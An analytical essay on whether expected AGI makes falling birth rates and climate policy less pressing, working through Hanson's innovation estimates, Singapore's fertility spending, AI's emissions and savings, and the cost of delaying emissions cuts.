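The economist Robin Hanson doubted that AI would arrive in time to offset falling birth rates. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he assumes that the world innovates in proportion to the size of its economy. He argues that a falling population will eventually shrink the economy and that innovation will then "grind to a halt", perhaps for centuries, unless cheap human-level AI replaces the missing people first.

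To estimate how much innovation is left, he compares two economies that start at the same size. One doubles every *D* years and the other halves every *H* years. Measured in years of starting output, the shrinking economy produces *H* ÷ ln 2 over the whole of the future. The growing one produces (*D* ÷ ln 2) × (2^(*T*/*D*) − 1) in its first *T* years. Setting the two equal gives

*T* = *D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*).

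Hanson puts *D* at 23.9 years, about the average since 1980, and assumes that the economy grows for another 30 years before it starts to shrink.

| Halving time (*H*) | Fertility rate that produces it | *T* | Years' worth of innovation left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.05 | 28 | 58 |
| 60 years | 1.48 | 43 | 73 |
| 120 years | 1.77 | 62 | 92 |

Hanson gives 1.68 for the slowest decline, but that fits a replacement rate of 2.0, not 2.1. The podcast hosts Luisa Rodriguez and Rob Wiblin also use a halving time of 60 years for countries with fertility below 1.5.

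These are years of innovation at the pace of a growing economy, so they don't translate directly into calendar dates. In the middle row, all the innovation left before the pause equals what a growing world would have produced by about 2097. That date implies that Hanson was writing in late 2023. He thought then that reaching human-level AI by the deadline would be "quite a challenge", and warned that policies to slow AI would make it even harder.

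His doubt looks much weaker now. Thompson describes a technology that often failed at basic arithmetic in 2022 and now finds security flaws better than the best coders. If AGI came in 2068, forty years later than the AI Futures Project expects, then on Hanson's middle assumptions the world would have used about 42 of its 73 years' worth of innovation by that date, with 31 still to come.

The deadline may also be too early, because Hanson assumes the economy shrinks as fast as the population, although output per person would probably still be rising. In the simplest version of Jones's model, if income per person starts out growing at 2% a year while the population falls by 1% a year, the economy keeps growing for 69 years. On the other hand, Hanson notes that a gradual slowdown before the peak would leave less innovation than the sudden switch from growth to decline that he assumes.

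One of Hanson's readers objected that the Black Death killed half of Europe and the Renaissance followed. Alexander makes a better version of this objection, noting that the century after 1820 produced railways, cars, electricity and aeroplanes with 10–20% of today's population. Since the early 1900s the number of researchers has grown about tenfold, but science has not sped up. He infers that if the number of researchers stopped growing, science would slow to a tenth of its present speed over a century anyway, and that losing 30% of the population would only reduce this to 7%. His argument is persuasive for a 30% fall in population, but the missing researchers would matter much more after a 96% fall.

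Alexander's "real argument", however, is that "2100 is not a real year". He gave only a 5–10% chance that the world would reach 2100 without AI or genetic engineering for intelligence changing everything. Hanson agrees that human-level AI would remove the problem, so their real disagreement is about when it will arrive.

### Is worrying about births a sensible hedge?

A couple who campaign for people to have more children answered this argument online, telling a sceptical reader that one could say "AI can fix it" about almost anything, including climate change and the dangers of AGI itself. Another reader replied that AI was more likely to lighten the load on workers than to solve either of those problems. A third, who had spent hours on the couple's arguments, said this was the crux for him. The readers are right about labour, because a shortage of office workers or scientists is one of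 the problems AGI would be most likely to solve.

In 2026, members of an online forum where many readers expect AGI soon discussed whether people with that expectation can consistently worry about falling birth rates. Their main example was Musk, who calls birth rates a top priority for every country despite his 2030 forecast for AI. Several participants doubted that many others held both views. One guessed that at most 5% of the people very worried about either AI or fertility were very worried about both.

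The obvious defence of Musk is that he is hedging. The person who had started the discussion replied that Musk would have to be wrong about AI by an enormous margin. If AGI took ten times as long as Musk expects, it would come in 2066, long before the world ran out of people. This critic also claimed that if every country had South Korea's birth rate, more than 2 billion people would still be alive in 200 years. That arithmetic was shaky, because at the rate of decline that Fernández-Villaverde gives for a fertility rate of 0.75, today's 8.2 billion would fall below 300 million in a century. But world fertility is far above 0.75, and even on Fernández-Villaverde's early date for the peak, the population would have been falling for only about ten years by 2066.

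The AGI argument works against fears of an empty planet but not against concerns about ageing, which is already expensive. Fernández-Villaverde says that in Spain pension costs have risen sharply, and that most right-wing voters under 50 now prefer a radical party to the mainstream conservatives their parents support.

More births wouldn't help Spain in time, though. A child born in 2027 will start work around 2050, and until then she is one more person for workers to support. A policy to raise births is therefore useful for funding pensions only if AGI still hasn't arrived by mid-century. Raising the retirement age or admitting more immigrants works much sooner, so either is a better hedge for anyone with short timelines.

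Spending to raise birth rates also has to work. Singapore has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in the 2026 financial year, Aris reports, and annual births have dropped below 30,000. That is more than S$230,000 per birth, although some of the money presumably goes to families with older children. Fertility still fell from 0.97 to 0.87 in 2025, though it might have fallen further without such incentives. A government that expects AGI before the babies grow up needs a very high return in a normal future to justify the spending, and nothing in Singapore's experience suggests one.

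Birth rates would matter more if AI development were paused for a long time, as one participant in the 2026 discussion pointed out. A five-year pause would make little difference, but with a fifty-year pause, children born in the next two decades would have to staff the hospitals and laboratories of the 2070s. People who want to stop AI for that long therefore have more reason to care about births than people who expect AGI in 2030. Another participant thought that AI short of AGI could automate enough work to keep up with a slowly falling population, which fits what Acemoglu and colleagues found for gentler declines.

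### Children who aren't needed as workers

Fernández-Villaverde calls himself a techno-optimist and hopes that AI-driven growth will help to pay for pensions. But he told Thompson that an English village where he spends holidays recently lost its pub because too few people live there. Neighbours used to meet at the pub, and he doesn't see how AI could replace that. He also forecasts that Catalan will die out as an everyday language, because Catalonia is taking in many immigrants whose children may learn it at school but don't speak it. Robots could staff a pub and an AI tutor could teach Catalan, but they wouldn't replace the people who meet there or speak the language to each other.

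AGI might lead people to have more children. Sumner imagines that if most people no longer had jobs, large families could become the centre of life, especially if technology made raising children cheaper and more fun. He can just as easily imagine people having so many entertaining toys that they have even fewer children. One fertility blogger is hopeful because American families reach replacement fertility at incomes of around $500,000, which powerful AI might let many people reach. But Thompson cites Chinese survey results in which the share of young women who wanted no children rose from about 5% in 2012 to 47% in 2023, and cheaper childcare does little for someone who doesn't want a child.

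Much then depends on why people care about births. If they want enough workers and researchers, AGI would do that work without more births. If they think more human lives are good in themselves, which philosophers dispute, they can expect AGI in 2030 and still want more children now, provided they also expect humanity to survive. That may be why Musk holds both views. But even people who value more lives for their own sake could wait if AGI led to artificial wombs and robot nannies, because a later generation could make up for the missing births. A couple in their late thirties who want a child of their own can't rely on a later generation.

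## Can climate policy wait for AI to solve climate change?

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the best-known case for leaving climate change to AI in October 2024. According to Business Insider, he said the world would miss its climate goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". His view had changed since CNBC's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt on the world's biggest problem* (2022), whose headline quoted his warning that without action on climate change "we really will be toast".

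Other technology leaders have made similar claims. Fortune (2024) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs he expects to become commonplace. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, suggested in 2026 that AI might offer a solution, according to Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026).

A more modest claim is that AI is one useful tool among many. Google's sustainability chief and the chair of Boston Consulting Group wrote that supporting AI might be among the most effective climate actions (Brandt and Lesser 2023). They presented it as a way to cut emissions this decade, so their argument is not a reason to delay other cuts.

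Schmidt is right that the world will probably miss its main goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. According to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO₂ emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), people will emit 43.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO₂) this year, and another 150 billion tonnes would use up the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C. The International Energy Agency (IEA) thinks the world is on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century, as Evans (2026) reported for the climate news site Carbon Brief.

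But further warming is still harmful after the world misses the 1.5°C target. Warming depends on the total CO₂ people have ever emitted, and *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) uses a central estimate of 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. Each additional 220 billion tonnes therefore adds about 0.1°C, whether or not the world has already passed 1.5°C.

### Inventing things and building them

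AI can already help run electricity grids. Operators have to match supply to demand at every moment, so they keep gas plants ready in case the wind drops. With better forecasts from AI, they need fewer of these plants, and with better monitoring, they can send more power through existing lines. In materials research, AI can predict which of thousands of compounds might make a good battery or solar cell, so laboratories can test only the most promising. It could also help engineers design fusion reactors and control the extremely hot fuel inside them.

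Some of these advances would make it cheaper to remove CO₂ from the air. In direct air capture, fans draw air over a material that binds CO₂, heat releases the gas, and pumps send it underground. Cheaper power or a material that needs less heat would lower the cost.

AGI could probably speed up all of this research, but the world already has many of the inventions it needs. Low-carbon sources generated about 43% of the world's electricity in 2025, according to a paper reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *Seven of 16 planetary vital signs are at record extremes, scientists report* (2026). Most of the remaining work is building solar farms, power lines and factories, and replacing boilers and cars. Temple (2024) similarly argued that Altman's promise misunderstands the problem because breakthroughs alone can't stop global warming.

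AGI could speed up construction too if it came with capable robots. *Sam Altman Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Altman expects robots to take over building AI infrastructure. Similar robots could put up wind turbines, and if they could also build more robots, all kinds of equipment would become much cheaper.

But before then, the expectation of AGI could make clean energy more expensive. Chow and colleagues argue that it should raise interest rates, which would hit solar farms hard because they cost a lot to build but very little to run. A developer who borrows $1 million for a solar farm and repays it over 30 years would pay about $51,000 a year at 3% interest and about $106,000 at 10%. High rates add less to the cost of power from a gas plant because much of that cost is fuel.

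Money doesn't remove every obstacle either. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, yet data-centre developers still struggle to get grid connections, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Robots could build more power lines, but governments would still have to approve the routes.

### What AI emits and what it could save

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use 950 in 2030, about 3% of global demand. It projects that their emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes a year by 2035. The IEA expects that by 2030 natural gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for American data centres and coal will supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China, according to Kitson (2026), *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*.

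Even so, 350 million tonnes is less than 1% of current CO₂ emissions. Ten years at that level would warm the planet by less than 0.002°C. If an AGI boom made the emissions ten times larger, the warming would still be below 0.02°C. Schmidt therefore has a decent argument against restricting AI for the sake of the climate, provided AI has a reasonable chance of helping. But this does not justify relaxing policy on the other 99% of emissions. Governments could also require data centres to use clean power.

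The companies' own emissions record doesn't inspire much confidence. Elsayed-Ali (2025) contrasted the promises of Altman and Schmidt with a 48% rise in Google's emissions and a 29% rise in Microsoft's over the preceding few years. Emissions have risen at Google, Microsoft and Meta, according to a September summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, published in *Media Monitor* (2026).

AI could prevent more emissions than it causes. The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates that widespread use of existing AI applications could cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035. That is about four times its main projection for data centre emissions, and about 4% of the world's CO₂ emissions from burning fuel in 2024. The savings come from measures such as better heating controls, which can save around 10% of a building's energy, and more efficient driving and routes, which can save 5–10%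 in transport.

The estimate leaves out breakthroughs that AI might bring, so it doesn't test what Schmidt or Altman have in mind. It also assumes that companies will adopt these tools widely, though the IEA sees "no momentum" that would ensure this. Energy firms lack staff with digital skills, and much of the data they need is fragmented. Some savings could also disappear if, for example, people switch from trains to self-driving cars.

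Oil companies also use AI. A 2026 paper in *npj Climate Action* modelled what happens if AI makes both fossil fuels and renewables cheaper to produce. It found that global emissions would rise by up to 1.8 billion tonnes a year (Roberts 2026, *At least for now, AI is making climate change worse*). Fossil fuels still dominate the energy supply, so a small improvement in producing them has a large effect. Holly Alpine, who co-wrote the paper, left Microsoft over its work for oil companies and now campaigns against it. Roberts asked whether the model undercounts AI's help for renewables. That is a reasonable worry, because solar power has become cheaper much faster than oil.

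This estimate and the IEA's cover different uses of AI, so both could be right. If they are, AI might raise emissions overall. A carbon price or a limit on drilling would change the result by making the extra oil less profitable to extract. The IEA similarly found that an AI-driven boost to GDP could raise global energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, but that energy policy and technology would have a much larger effect. If AI stays at this modest level, it makes climate policy more useful.

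Climate advocates object that the promise mostly serves the companies making it. Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, collected prominent claims about AI's climate benefits and found that only 26% cited published academic research, while 36% cited no evidence. Most of the claims were about older, narrow AI that uses little energy, but companies use these claims to defend the huge data centres that run chatbots. Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, adds that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI.

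These are good reasons to distrust the companies' current claims. They have less bearing on whether AGI would help, because a chatbot's record in 2026 is weak evidence about machines that could do the work of millions of engineers.

### The cost of ten more years

Suppose the world intends to cut its emissions to zero over several decades but first spends ten years emitting as much as it does now. Once the cuts begin, they go at the same pace as they would have without the delay. The extra CO₂ is then simply

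years of delay × 43.3 billion tonnes.

| Delay | Extra CO₂ (billion tonnes) | Extra warming | Cost of removing it at $200 a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 217 | 0.10°C | $43 trillion |
| 10 years | 433 | 0.19°C | $87 trillion |
| 30 years | 1,299 | 0.58°C | $260 trillion |

The ten-year delay could add 0.12°C to 0.27°C of warming, based on the UN climate science panel's likely range, as quoted in Open Risk Manual's *Transient Climate Response to Cumulative CO2 Emissions*. The table overstates the effect of delaying policy if cheaper solar power and electric cars reduce emissions anyway. The Global Carbon Project expects fossil emissions to fall by 0.4% this year, though partly because the Iran conflict has disrupted oil supplies.

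The price is even less certain. State of CDR (2026), a regular assessment of carbon dioxide removal, reports estimates from under $10 to over $1,000 a tonne, with the upper end above $200 for most methods. Planting trees is among the cheaper methods, but land is limited. According to the assessment's more reliable estimates, most methods could each remove around 1 billion tonnes a year.

Carbon Brief reports that the world removes 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, nearly all of it with forests and other conventional methods. Newer methods such as direct air capture remove only about 2 million tonnes. They are growing by 40% a year, roughly as fast as solar power has grown, but that isn't fast enough. Governments' plans add up to 3.6 billion tonnes a year by 2050, whereas returning to 1.5°C would take 8.8 billion, according to Baxter and Wilson (2026). Removing the carbon dioxide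 added by a ten-year delay would take 49 years, even if the world could remove 8.8 billion tonnes a year and used all of that capacity for it.

Technology companies pay for some carbon removal. In June 2026, Google, Anthropic and others pledged nearly $1 billion (Hale, 2026, *Google, Anthropic, Salesforce and others pledge nearly $1 billion*). At $200 a tonne, that would buy about 5 million tonnes, roughly what the world emits in an hour. That month, a Canadian company also delivered North America's first verified credits from direct air capture (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Canadian company delivers North America’s first direct air capture carbon credits*).

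Carbon removal also can't undo all the damage done in the meantime. It won't bring back people who died in heatwaves or species that went extinct, and a collapsed ice sheet wouldn't regrow for a very long time. Carbon Brief reports that the climate scientist Ed Hawkins told journalists "there's no going back" for many consequences of warming. Cooling the planet may also be harder than warming it. Forster and colleagues note that removing a tonne of CO2 probably cancels the warming from emitting one if the world overshoots its carbon budget slightly, but that in some models removal works less well after larger overshoots.

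### Could a richer world clean up later?

The best defence of Schmidt's view is that a world with AGI could easily afford the clean-up. Spread over 50 years, $87 trillion is about $1.7 trillion a year, or roughly 1.5% of current world GDP. If AGI made the world economy ten times larger, the share would be 0.15%, even if the price of removal didn't fall. Such a world could also cool the planet quickly by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. But that would leave the CO₂ in place, so the oceans would stay more acidic, and the warming would return fast if the spraying stopped suddenly.

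So the cost wouldn't be the main problem if AGI had made the world rich, but AGI might arrive later than expected. Someone who postpones emissions cuts until 2031 because she expects AGI then is planning for the first row of the table. If AGI takes until 2056, she ends up in the last row. She could start cutting emissions sooner than that, but a gas plant built for a data centre in 2028 may run for decades.

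Even if AGI arrives on time, somebody has to pay for CO₂ removal. Burying CO₂ benefits everyone a little but earns no money unless governments pay for it or require it. Schmidt thinks the world will miss its climate goals because it isn't organised to meet them, and the same lack of organisation could stop it from paying for removal. Jacobin similarly argues against Huang that technology may not change politics quickly enough. AGI could make removal so cheap that one rich country or company did it alone, but that is a further assumption.

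The owners of robots and power plants may also prefer to use them for something other than burying carbon. If running more AI earns more, companies will build data centres first, as Altman expects. An economy growing at 30% a year could then use enough fossil power to raise emissions sharply before anyone cleaned up the carbon.

Short timelines justify postponing some of the most expensive emissions cuts. Suppose that without AGI, removing a tonne of CO₂ in 2046 will cost $200. At a real interest rate of 3%, that is worth about $111 today, so any cut that costs less than that per tonne is cheaper than removal later. If someone thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will make removal free by then, the expected cost falls to $40, or about $22 today. She should still support every cut that costs less than $22 a tonne, and somewhat more expensive ones, because the $22 doesn't include the damage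 the CO₂ does before 2046.
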